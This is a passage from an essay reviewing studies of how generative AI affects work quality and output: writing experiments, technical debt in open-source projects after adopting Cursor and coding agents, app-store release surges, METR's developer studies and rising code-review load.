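Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. In early 2023, for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails. People who could use ChatGPT took 40 percent less time than the 27 minutes the others needed, and experienced professionals who did not know which texts involved AI rated their work 18 percent higher. Participants could stop when they liked and earned bonuses for good grades.

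The people with access to ChatGPT also stopped early. A third said they had submitted its first answer without editing it. Those who did edit spent an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and longer edits were not associated with better grades. Human writers using ChatGPT scored no higher than unedited ChatGPT output. Their quality curve was flat almost from the start, and flatter than the illustrators'. Access to ChatGPT still raised quality, because its draft was better than what most of them would have written.

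People who had done badly on an earlier task without AI gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had done well kept their grade and saved about ten minutes. Stopping at the draft makes work worse only when the person's own finished version would have been better, which is probably more common the more skilled the person is. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes a study in which letting AI do most of the writing lowered the quality of more skilled people's work.

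Noy and Zhang also tested whether a bonus for high grades would keep people working longer. Some participants could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7 out of 7, but they saved as much time as those who weren't offered the bonus. The tasks didn't require exact facts or knowledge of a particular company, so they lacked much of the checking that makes finishing slow elsewhere.

### Consultants with a misleading spreadsheet

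Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a similar experiment that year with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Half of the consultants answered 18 questions to develop an idea for a new shoe, some with GPT-4 and some without. Graders scored the answers written with AI about 30 percent higher. But nobody could leave early, because the last question asked for an outline of a 2,500-word article and was meant to fill any remaining time. The experiment shows what AI can add when people have to stay, but it did not test when they would stop if they could.

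The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes and were right 84 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes and were right 71 percent of the time. A third group, who had GPT-4 and some training in how to use it, took 26 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time.

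This is the clearest early case of people working less with AI and getting a worse result. The shorter time need not have caused the errors, since the consultants may have believed a wrong answer, but the obvious way to catch it would have been to spend ten more minutes with the interview notes. The recommendations written with AI were also more persuasive. Graders who did not know the right answer scored their coherence at 6.9 and 7.3 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the consultants without AI. AI made even the wrong recommendations more coherent, so a client would have had trouble telling that anyone had skipped the checking.

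### Experiments since 2025

Newer experiments in which people choose their own working time show smaller time savings. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a boss about a business problem, using a short report with a table and a figure. Half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Everyone had up to an hour and could win gift cards worth up to $18 for good answers. Access to AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more, but it saved only 1 to 1.5 minutes out of about 10.5.

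Even so, the participants left a good deal unfinished. Of those who used the assistant, 64 percent pasted its full text into their answers. Only 13 percent of the less educated people with access to it, and 21 percent of the more educated, scored near the maximum, although all of them had most of the hour left. People with access still did better than those without AI. Afterwards, without the assistant, they also answered questions about the problem at least as well as the other group, which seems to conflict with the finding about the reading problems.

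Time savings in ordinary jobs may be small as well. In the survey for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used generative AI in the previous week worked 3.8 percent less on average, and about half of them saved almost no time.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) varied what they paid participants for. In their first experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with AI wrote for an average of 18.6 minutes, compared with 20.6 for those without. The 20-minute limit, with five extra minutes for stories of the wrong length, limited how large this gap could be. Nine in ten AI users asked for at least one complete draft, but most of them then revised it, and the finished stories were much less alike than the AI's first drafts.

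In a second experiment, 400 people wrote a product pitch for a digital camera. Some could win a bonus if their pitch was among the most original, and others earned one for meeting a standard of technical quality. Those competing on originality copied less from the AI, whose text supplied 67 percent of the short word sequences in their typical pitch, compared with 87 percent in the technical-quality group. Their pitches were more varied and slightly weaker technically. They did most of the extra work by editing the text themselves, with little additional prompting.

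## Open-source projects after adopting the coding tool Cursor

Unlike the illustrators in the experiment, programmers can move straight on to the next piece of work, and whatever they leave unfinished stays in the program. Shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier are called *technical debt*. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) measured how this debt grew in open-source projects on GitHub, where anyone can inspect their code and history.

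### 806 projects with a Cursor file

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can read a whole project, change many files at once, run the program and try to fix what fails. Users can store standing instructions for the AI in a file inside the project, and the project's history shows when that file was added. He et al. found such files in 3,306 projects. They kept the 806 that at least ten GitHub users had starred, which excludes most toy projects and coursework. They treated the date of the first file as the adoption date, which ranged from January 2024 to March 2025. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer.

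The study compared adopters with similar projects that never adopted Cursor. It estimated each project's chance of adopting Cursor from its age and its recent activity, month by month over half a year. It then matched every adopter with three non-adopters that had a similar chance and used the same programming language. Many adopters shared a match, so the comparison group came to 1,380 projects.

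From January 2024 to August 2025, the researchers measured each project's speed by its monthly number of commits (saved batches of changes) and lines added. They measured quality with SonarQube, a program that scans code without running it. SonarQube counts warnings about likely errors, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. It also scores complexity (how hard the code is to follow) and measures the share of duplicated lines. The researchers used projects that had not yet adopted Cursor to predict how each adopter would have developed without it, then compared the prediction with what happened.

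A Cursor file shows that somebody set the tool up, but not how much anyone used it. Some projects in the comparison group may have used Cursor without leaving a file, and 382 of the adopters may also have used other AI tools. The study therefore compares visible adopters with ordinary practice, which already included some AI. The results hold up fairly well despite this problem. In projects where the people who edited the Cursor file also wrote at least 80 percent of the commits, warnings and complexity rose more than average, as expected if Cursor was the cause.

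### A two-month burst and a lasting rise in warnings

In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have without Cursor. The gain was gone after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, projects added 29 percent more lines on average, and the number of commits did not change measurably.

Warnings rose by 30 percent and complexity by 42 percent, and both stayed high after the burst ended. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7 percent, which could be due to chance.

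Most of the new warnings concerned untidy code. In a sample of 195,010 warnings from the adopters, the average project gained 33 warnings a month about naming conventions after adoption, up from 12 before. Warnings about leftover code, such as unused variables, rose from 7 to 23. Warnings about logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7 a month, and those about security from 1.8 to 3.8. Warnings about outdated library functions fell. This comparison has no control group, but it suggests that the extra debt mostly affects programmers who later work on the code, and that users would notice little of it.

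The number of warnings is also a poor measure of the work needed to fix them. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (da Mota, 2026) reports SonarQube scans of nine web apps that three tools generated from the same request in May 2026. SonarQube counted 463 issues in the three apps made with Replit and estimated 28 hours to fix them. It found fewer issues, 390, in the three made with Lovable, but estimated 63 hours to fix them.

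The quality result is less certain than the speed result. He and colleagues analysed their data with three versions of difference-in-differences, and all three showed more lines added. Two also showed more warnings and complexity. The third, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters before averaging, showed 10 percent fewer warnings and 4 percent less complexity, but neither decrease was distinguishable from zero. Many of the monthly groups contained fewer than 100 projects, so this version could easily miss a real effect. The researchers still advise caution about the quality findings.

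### Did the debt slow the projects down?

A second analysis estimated how the measures affect one another over time. Code size accounted for most of a project's warnings. At equal size and pace of growth, Cursor projects had no more warnings than others, though their code was about 9 percent more complex.

This only partly fits the strict form of the last-20-percent argument, in which producers stop working on each item earlier. Developers on the Cursor projects seem to have written much more code, with about the usual number of warnings for its size, but did not increase cleanup to match. The code was also somewhat more tangled, which is closer to what the argument predicts.

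The accumulated debt slowed later work. When complexity doubled, a project added about 39 percent fewer lines the next month, and when warnings doubled, about 33 percent fewer. (The paper's text gives 64.5 and 50.3 percent, but these come from taking 2^0.718 − 1 and 2^0.588 − 1. A fall is 1 − 2^−0.718 and 1 − 2^−0.588.)

This effect is too weak to explain why the burst ended. In the same analysis, the estimated boost from Cursor was 184 percent, so a project that would have added 100 lines a month would add 284. A 42 percent rise in complexity would reduce that to about 220, still more than twice the original pace. He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300 percent, or warnings by roughly 500 percent, to cancel the boost, which they call unlikely.

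The researchers think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated when it struggled with harder tasks, and stopped using it. The speed gain persisted in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor file, which supports this explanation, although people may also edit the file more in months when they are busy anyway. If the researchers are right, the technical debt Cursor caused remained after many developers had stopped using it.

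### Why code written twice as fast must cost half as much to maintain

In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (May 2026), James Shore, who has consulted for startups whose teams had slowed down, calculates how maintenance builds up over several years. He counts fixing bugs, cleaning up code and updating outside components as maintenance, but not adding features. He assumes that each month of coding creates 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in each year after that. Under these assumptions, a team that starts a new program spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months.

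If a team writes twice as much code and each piece takes as much work to maintain as before, the maintenance work the team creates doubles. If each piece also takes twice as much work to maintain, it quadruples. The team keeps its gain only if the maintenance work per piece falls in proportion to the increase in speed, so code written twice as fast must take half as much work to maintain.

Suppose a team works 20 days a month, and every 20 days' worth of code needs one day of upkeep in each later month. This is more upkeep than Shore assumes, so it cuts into the time for new code sooner. The team already spends 8 days a month on upkeep, which leaves 12 for new code. AI now doubles its coding speed, so those 12 days yield 24 days' worth of code. Next month's upkeep rises by 24/20 = 1.2 days, to 9.2. The remaining 10.8 days yield 21.6 days' worth of code, and output keeps falling in later months.

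The table gives the amount of new code per month, measured in days of work at the old speed.

| Month | No AI | AI, usual upkeep | AI, double upkeep | AI, half upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 19.4 | 15.4 | 21.7 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 14.2 | 7.9 | 18.6 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 13.7 |
| 18 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 |

Only the team whose new code needs half the usual upkeep stays twice as fast as a team without AI. With the usual upkeep, the AI team is slower after 18 months than if it had never used the tool. Giving up the tool doesn't help, because the team still has to maintain the code. If that team stopped using AI after a year, it would have 3.4 days a month for new code, compared with 6.5 for a team that never started.

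Shore's charts show the same pattern. A three-year-old team doubles its output with AI, then returns to its old pace after 19 months if the new code needs the usual maintenance, or after 5 months if it needs twice as much. Shore invented the survey of developers behind his 10-day and 5-day figures, but he says the figures match his experience and their exact values don't change the point.

The charts show how fast a team works, not how much it has delivered. In the example, the AI team with the usual upkeep has written 172 days' worth of new code by the end of the first year, compared with 110 for the team without AI. A company that needs features this year might sensibly accept a slower team later. Teams can also delete code that nobody uses.

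Shore mentions another solution, AI that speeds up maintenance itself. If the tool halved the time spent maintaining all the team's code, old and new, the team would have 16 days a month for new code instead of 12. This matters more as agents take on repairs as well as new features.

None of the studies of open-source projects measured hours spent on upkeep. But the Cursor projects had as many warnings as other projects of their size, and slightly more complex code, so their upkeep per line was probably closer to the usual amount than to half that amount.

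### Projects that adopted newer agents

The tools the Cursor adopters used have since changed a great deal, and Cursor's agent arrived only in November 2024. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies the same method to projects that began accepting work from more independent agents, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code, mostly between May and July 2025. These agents submit pull requests, proposed changes that a project can accept or reject. The agent was the first visible AI tool in 401 projects, and another 117 had already used an AI code editor. The table compares the average changes with those for Cursor, and an asterisk marks changes that could be due to chance.

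| | Cursor adopters | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects new to AI sped up and were still adding many more lines of code after six months, so the brief speedup among Cursor adopters was not the general rule. Code complexity rose both in these projects and in those that already had an AI editor. In the second group, complexity was already rising two months before the projects adopted their first agent, so the agent can't be the only cause.

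Some of these projects had files of instructions for the AI, such as coding standards or rules about what it must never do. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares projects with and without such files. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 27 percent in those with instructions and by 53 percent in those without. Warnings rose by 14 and 24 percent respectively. Both groups made more commits.

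If the instruction files were responsible, adding them would be an easy remedy. But the projects that had them were also more popular, with a median of 174 stars against 55, and probably had more careful teams. Some teams may have written the files only after adopting the agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test.

Damage to a program's overall structure has been harder to find. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted AI agents with 77 that did not, counting structural faults such as groups of components that all depend on one another. In the six months after adoption, the number of faults barely changed while the amount of code grew by 13 percent. Faults per thousand lines therefore fell by 7 percent, which a team judging its AI tools by that measure could easily mistake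 for an improvement in structure.

### Following the code itself

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied individual changes instead of whole projects. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, they scanned code before and after each of 302,600 commits made by AI tools up to early 2026. About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one new issue. In one case, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant that it never defined. The script crashed, and a maintainer repaired it three weeks later.

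The AI tools also removed 439,817 minor maintainability problems and added 432,748, a slight net improvement. But they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The latest version of the code still contained 22.7 percent of all the issues they introduced. The share was nearly the same for issues less than three months old (21.3 percent) and more than nine months old (22.8 percent), which suggests that developers fix most problems early and leave the rest. Liu and colleagues did not scan human commits, so they can't say whether people would have done better.

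In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) compared code written by agents with code written by people. They followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later change altered or deleted it. Agents' lines and people's lines changed at similar rates overall, but corrections such as bug fixes were 46 percent more frequent for agents' lines. In Shore's terms, agents' code needed about the usual amount of upkeep, but more of that upkeep was repair. Agents' code also needed more upkeep in projects that accepted more changes without review, about 6 percent more for every 10 percentage points added to the share of unreviewed changes.

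Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a more favourable result for pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Projects reversed 11.5 percent of changes by people within 90 days of accepting them, compared with 6.1 percent of changes by Codex and 14.5 percent by Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ measurably from the human rate. Kraishan concludes that "the feared debt has not materialized on these measures". But 90 days is a short time for debt to show, and people may give agents easier tasks.

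*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) found the same disagreement across 266 academic and practitioner sources. Most of the comparable sources reported early productivity gains and more maintenance work later, but enough disagreed that the paper rated the evidence for both effects as weak.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that a person supervises, mostly Copilot, usually stayed unchanged longer than human code. Code from Devin, which works alone, changed sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 versions of the analysis that treated every line as independent. Lines in one project often change together, and once the analysis allowed for that, only 3 of the 22 versions still showed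 a difference.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data, and in each case a single choice changed the result. For Xia and Miller's design, the finding of extra corrections to agents' code depended on how the software sorted changes into bug fixes and other work. Programmers may leave code unchanged because it works or because nobody understands it well enough to touch it, so unchanged code is not necessarily good.

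## From code written to apps used

Warnings and later repairs describe code inside a project, but users benefit only once they use a released program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code produced with AI reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers for about 30 weeks after each adopted an AI coding tool. They also counted new apps in four online stores and estimated how much people used them.

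### Three generations of coding tools

The developers used three kinds of tool. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot introduced in 2022, suggests the next lines while a programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code and the agent in Cursor, work while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, such as the remote version of OpenAI's Codex, take a task, work on it alone and submit a pull request.

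Demirer and colleagues dated each adoption from Microsoft's internal records or from traces in public code, such as an instruction file for Claude. They compared each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool but had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately.

The table shows how much weekly activity had grown 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column counts only what the autonomous agents added.

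| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of all three kinds of tool and estimate that together they raise lines of code 17-fold, commits by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The increase in lines probably overstates the gain, because agents write wordier code than people do. The drop from commits to releases is more informative. However, the totals combine estimates for different developers in different years, and no group went through all three steps.

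Some of the rise in commits may also come from timing, because people often try new tools when they are busy. Measured by the same method, commits were also 23 percent higher in the long run among users of Docker, a packaging tool without AI, though this is far below the 109 percent for interactive agents.

The figure for releases probably misses some gains. It counts how many of a developer's recent projects had a release in a given week, so a project that goes from one release a week to three looks unchanged. It also leaves out developers who had no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption, and they make up most of the sample. Someone who shipped a first program thanks to AI would not be counted.

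### Why most of the gain disappears

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a *weak link*, a step in production that limits total output however fast the other steps become. In their model, software passes through the six stages in the table. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human work, such as checking that a file works or deciding whether a change belongs in the project. Autocomplete speeds up only the first stage, and only part of the gain carries over at each later stage.

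How much work gets through a stage depends on how easily incoming work can substitute for human effort. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, far below 1, so extra code is of little use until somebody has dealt with it. A 1 percent increase in incoming work is estimated to raise a stage's output by 0.75 percent.

Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by *A*, while people put the same effort into the next stage as before. That stage's output then grows by a factor of

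(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If the amount of code doubles, the bracket equals 0.75/8 + 0.25, or 0.344, and the next stage produces 1.43 times as much. If AI supplied unlimited code, the first term would fall to zero and the next stage would produce only 1.59 times as much. Applying the formula to each stage in turn gives the following gains.

| | Twice as much code | Unlimited code |
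|---|---|---|
| Files | +43% | +59% |
| Commits | +25% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +17% | +20% |
| Projects | +11% | +14% |
| Releases | +8% | +9% |

Unlimited code would therefore raise releases only slightly more than doubling the code would. But the result is sensitive to the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.25, unlimited code would raise releases by 31 percent.

Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and the estimate is rough. They fitted two parameters to five data points from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and assumed that both parameters were the same at every stage. They also held human effort fixed, although a programmer who types less can spend more time reviewing, which would allow more of the gain to reach later stages.

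A weak link lowers quality when people release work without finishing it. If developers insist on finishing everything, slow finishing limits the number of releases, but each is as good as before. The GitHub developers released only 30 percent more, so most of their extra code did not become extra products. App stores are a better place to look for people who release unfinished work, because newcomers can submit apps there too.

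### More apps, about the same use

Demirer and colleagues counted between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in the Apple App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. The number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, barely changed.

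For all of these except SourceForge, they added up how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, counting ratings at Apple and downloads at Google Play and Chrome. The totals stayed about level at Apple and Google Play and fell at Chrome, where they had already been falling before the agents arrived. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads from 18 to 31 percent.

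Commercial analysts see the same surge at Apple. The research firm Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Tilley, *The Vibe Coding Effect*, 2026). Its competitor Appfigures put the rise in the same quarter at 60 percent. In the first half of the year, according to Sensor Tower, new apps doubled to about 560,000, while downloads of all apps, old and new, grew 2 percent to 17.6 billion (New York Times report in The Star, *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?*, 2026).

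At that pace, 2026 will easily pass the record of about 890,000 new apps, set in 2016 when people still wrote them by hand. The timing of the surge suggests that AI coding tools are behind it, but The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* cautions that it could be a coincidence.

Apple's staff review apps and updates before release. Some developers complained this year of long waits, in one case about a month. According to The Star, Apple spokesman Peter Ajemian said that this app had needed additional technical review, and that Apple consistently reviews 90 percent of submissions within 48 hours. He also said that all apps are "held to the same high standards for quality, privacy and security". A fixed minimum standard can keep out broken or dangerous apps, but it doesn't stop average quality from falling, since many more apps could pass by a small margin.

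Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, thinks having many apps that somebody might use once is not necessarily a problem, because an online store does not run out of shelf space. He does see a risk that there will be more junk and that people with harmful apps will find it easier to get them into the store.

### Why an unused app may still be a good one

Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why use stayed flat. The additional apps may be worse, or people may not have the time and attention to find them. The second explanation is an example of *dilution*, in which each product gets fewer sales or less attention because the number of products grows faster than demand. If twice as many apps share the same total use, the average app gets half as much, even if every app is as good as before.

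The share of apps without an audience can also rise while more apps find one. In early 2025, about 21 of every 100 new Apple apps reached ten ratings within three months. If the number of new apps then grew by 84 percent and the share reaching ten ratings fell to 14 percent, about 26 of 184 would reach that mark. This is only a rough check because it combines two data sources, but it suggests that the number of new apps with a modest audience has held up. Any fall in the share would then come from growth in apps that hardly anyone uses. Those apps could come from newcomers, from established developers releasing extra apps on the side, or both, but the store totals do not show who made them.

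Demirer and colleagues also consider whether people might be switching to new apps that suit them better, which would help users without raising total use. They reject this because such apps should attract at least a small audience. Their argument overlooks apps meant for a handful of people. The school-trips app would serve a single school and would probably never get ten ratings, even if every teacher there loved it.

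Apps can also take a while to gain users. The researchers had barely a year of data on apps from the period of coding agents, and followed each app for three months. They also didn't measure updates, so their counts would miss an old app that improved a great deal.

Downloads don't track the time spent making an app either. The New York Times report describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. He spent five weeks building a prototype of a news reader with AI and two more preparing it for the App Store, and it got 1,300 downloads. He made his next app, which turns photos into digital stamps, in about a week, and it got 20,000 downloads.

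A writer for MacStories, a website about Apple software, looked at the apps themselves and saw less of a decline. Developers send the site their apps in the hope of a review. *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports a surge in submissions since late 2025 but no meaningful fall in the proportion of good ones, and concludes that "the tidal wave we've seen so far isn't slop". Experienced developers were releasing new apps more often and updating their existing ones faster.

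This is one person's impression of a selected group, since developers who ask for a review probably care more about their apps than those who don't. The writer admits that the site may be somewhat insulated. But the strict form of the last-20-percent argument is about established developers like these, and a reviewer would probably have noticed if they had started submitting unfinished apps.

### Will better models do the finishing?

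The main objection to the last-20-percent argument is that the problem is temporary, because better models will do the finishing too. The three generations of tools partly support this. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, twice as much as autocomplete. Under the estimates above, a tool that only wrote code could raise releases by about 9 percent at most, so interactive agents must also have helped with later stages. Early Claude Code users' commits rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, which suggests that the new model caused the increase rather than practice with the tool. Demirer and colleagues expect that the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages.

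Autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, while interactive agents raised commits by 109 percent and releases by 20 percent. So far, then, the gain in releases has shrunk relative to the gain in commits, from more than a quarter of it to less than a fifth. Among the interactive tools, only Claude Code clearly raised releases, by 29 percent, and its users may be unusually skilled.

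The best-known evidence that AI slows down expert programmers is from early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had experienced open-source developers list tasks in their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The 16 developers nevertheless believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, as Willison noted at the time.

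Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks, and got different results. AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the original group and by 4 percent for the new one, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers these numbers too low because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

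The 19 percent slowdown is therefore out of date, but time per task cannot show whether developers use the time they save to finish their work. Some of METR's participants said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Respondents reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both figures are guesses, and METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the first trial's participants had been.

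Another METR study comes closer to measuring how far a draft is from a finished change. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 265 AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether AI or a person had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. After METR adjusted for this, they would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were merely untidy.

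The five models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Successive Claude models failed fewer tests but at first drew more complaints about untidy code, and then those complaints declined too. Test results improved slightly faster than the maintainers' verdicts, though the difference was uncertain. METR does not regard the rejections as a fundamental limit, because the models had one attempt and no feedback.

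Models have since become much better at long tasks. METR measures this with the *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In January the best estimate for any model was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that it had reached about 12 hours by early March, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Estimates at this length are imprecise because METR has few tasks that long. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures and found that errors in the human task times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the rate of improvement held up.

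Some of this progress shows up in real products. The research group Epoch AI analysed accepted changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that a small but growing share of working days produced changes that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. Other AI models estimated those hours, and the people working on Codex are among the most skilled users of such tools.

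The time horizon supports the objection less than it appears to. A producer who gives ten 12-hour tasks to a model with a 12-hour horizon gets about five good results and five bad ones, and someone has to sort them. Automatic tests can do much of this sorting where success is easy to define. An agent can test whether the school-trips app accepts a birth date in the future, and a good one may now do so without being asked. It's harder to test whether teachers would find the app convenient.

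METR's newest results show the same divide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models continued to improve exponentially on tasks with checkable answers but did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

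The best evidence for the objection comes from METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, summarises the result. Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. If human effort limited output as tightly as an elasticity of 0.25 implies, a bottleneck should have been easier to find.

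Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An AI laboratory also differs from an app developer, because it can measure many of its improvements with automatic tests and its engineers have the best models. The finding still makes it more likely that AI will take over much of the finishing work in software, starting with the parts that tests can check.

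Better finishing might do little to increase the number of people who use new apps. Even if AI had polished all 560,000 apps that appeared in the first half of 2026, they would still have competed for users who downloaded only 2 percent more apps than the year before.

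## Who does the finishing: code reviewers, colleagues and bug-report readers

The producer in the 1,200-hour example earned $60 an hour by selling drafts with their faults unfixed. A producer can earn more if somebody else finishes the drafts for free. Each item then sells for $100 and takes one hour of the producer's time, although the total work is still 11 hours. Buyers get a finished product, so neither prices nor ratings show that somebody else did the finishing.

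Passing unfinished work to a colleague can save time. Someone who knows a program well may repair a draft in three hours when its writer would have needed ten. The group loses time only if the recipient needs longer than the sender would have, or if the work was not worth doing at all. Counting each person's output does not show whether a hand-off saved or wasted time.

### Bigger changes and longer queues

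In most software companies, another programmer reviews a pull request before the team merges it into the program. Osmani's essay on the 80 percent problem cites figures about this step from Faros, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. For its 2025 report on what it calls the AI productivity paradox, Faros analysed up to two years of records from 1,255 teams with more than 10,000 developers. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, developers merged 98 percent more pull requests, the average pull request was 154 percent larger, and time in review rose by 91 percent.

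Twice as many pull requests, each two and a half times as large, add up to about five times as much code to read. Reviewers either spent far more time reading or read each line less carefully. We can't tell which from these figures, because time in review measures how long a pull request stays in review, including the wait, not how many hours anyone spends reading it.

On most teams the same people write and review code. A developer who saves an hour of writing and then spends an extra hour reviewing a colleague's larger pull request has saved no time, which may be why Faros found no measurable company-wide improvement in 2025.

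Management targets can make the problem worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Under such a target, an engineer gets the same credit for a pull request that a reviewer had to fix as for one that needed no correction.

Faros repeated its analysis this year with 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. The table shows the changes between low and high AI use in both reports. Incidents are failures in the live product, such as outages.

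| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16% |
| Size of a pull request | +154% | +51% |
| Time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | −45% (by division) | +29% |
| Incidents per pull request | not measured | +243% |

The 2026 figures come from Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) and *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Companies now seem to get more done as well, since developers completed 66 percent more epics, the large pieces of work that teams divide into tasks. But pull requests waited more than twice as long for a first review, according to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, and 31 percent more were merged without any review. Faros describes a workplace where it is "easy to begin and hard to finish", and the number of tasks that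 developers started and then left untouched for a week or more rose by 26 percent.

Faros has a commercial reason to find problems that its software could measure. Its method also has no comparison group. Most teams have used more AI each quarter, so a team's high-AI quarters are usually its latest ones, and the method attributes the effects of any other changes over that time, such as layoffs or a larger code base, to AI. Faros reported only statistically significant results, and it says part of the difference between the two years comes from a different mix of companies.

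### Twice the changes, twice the defects

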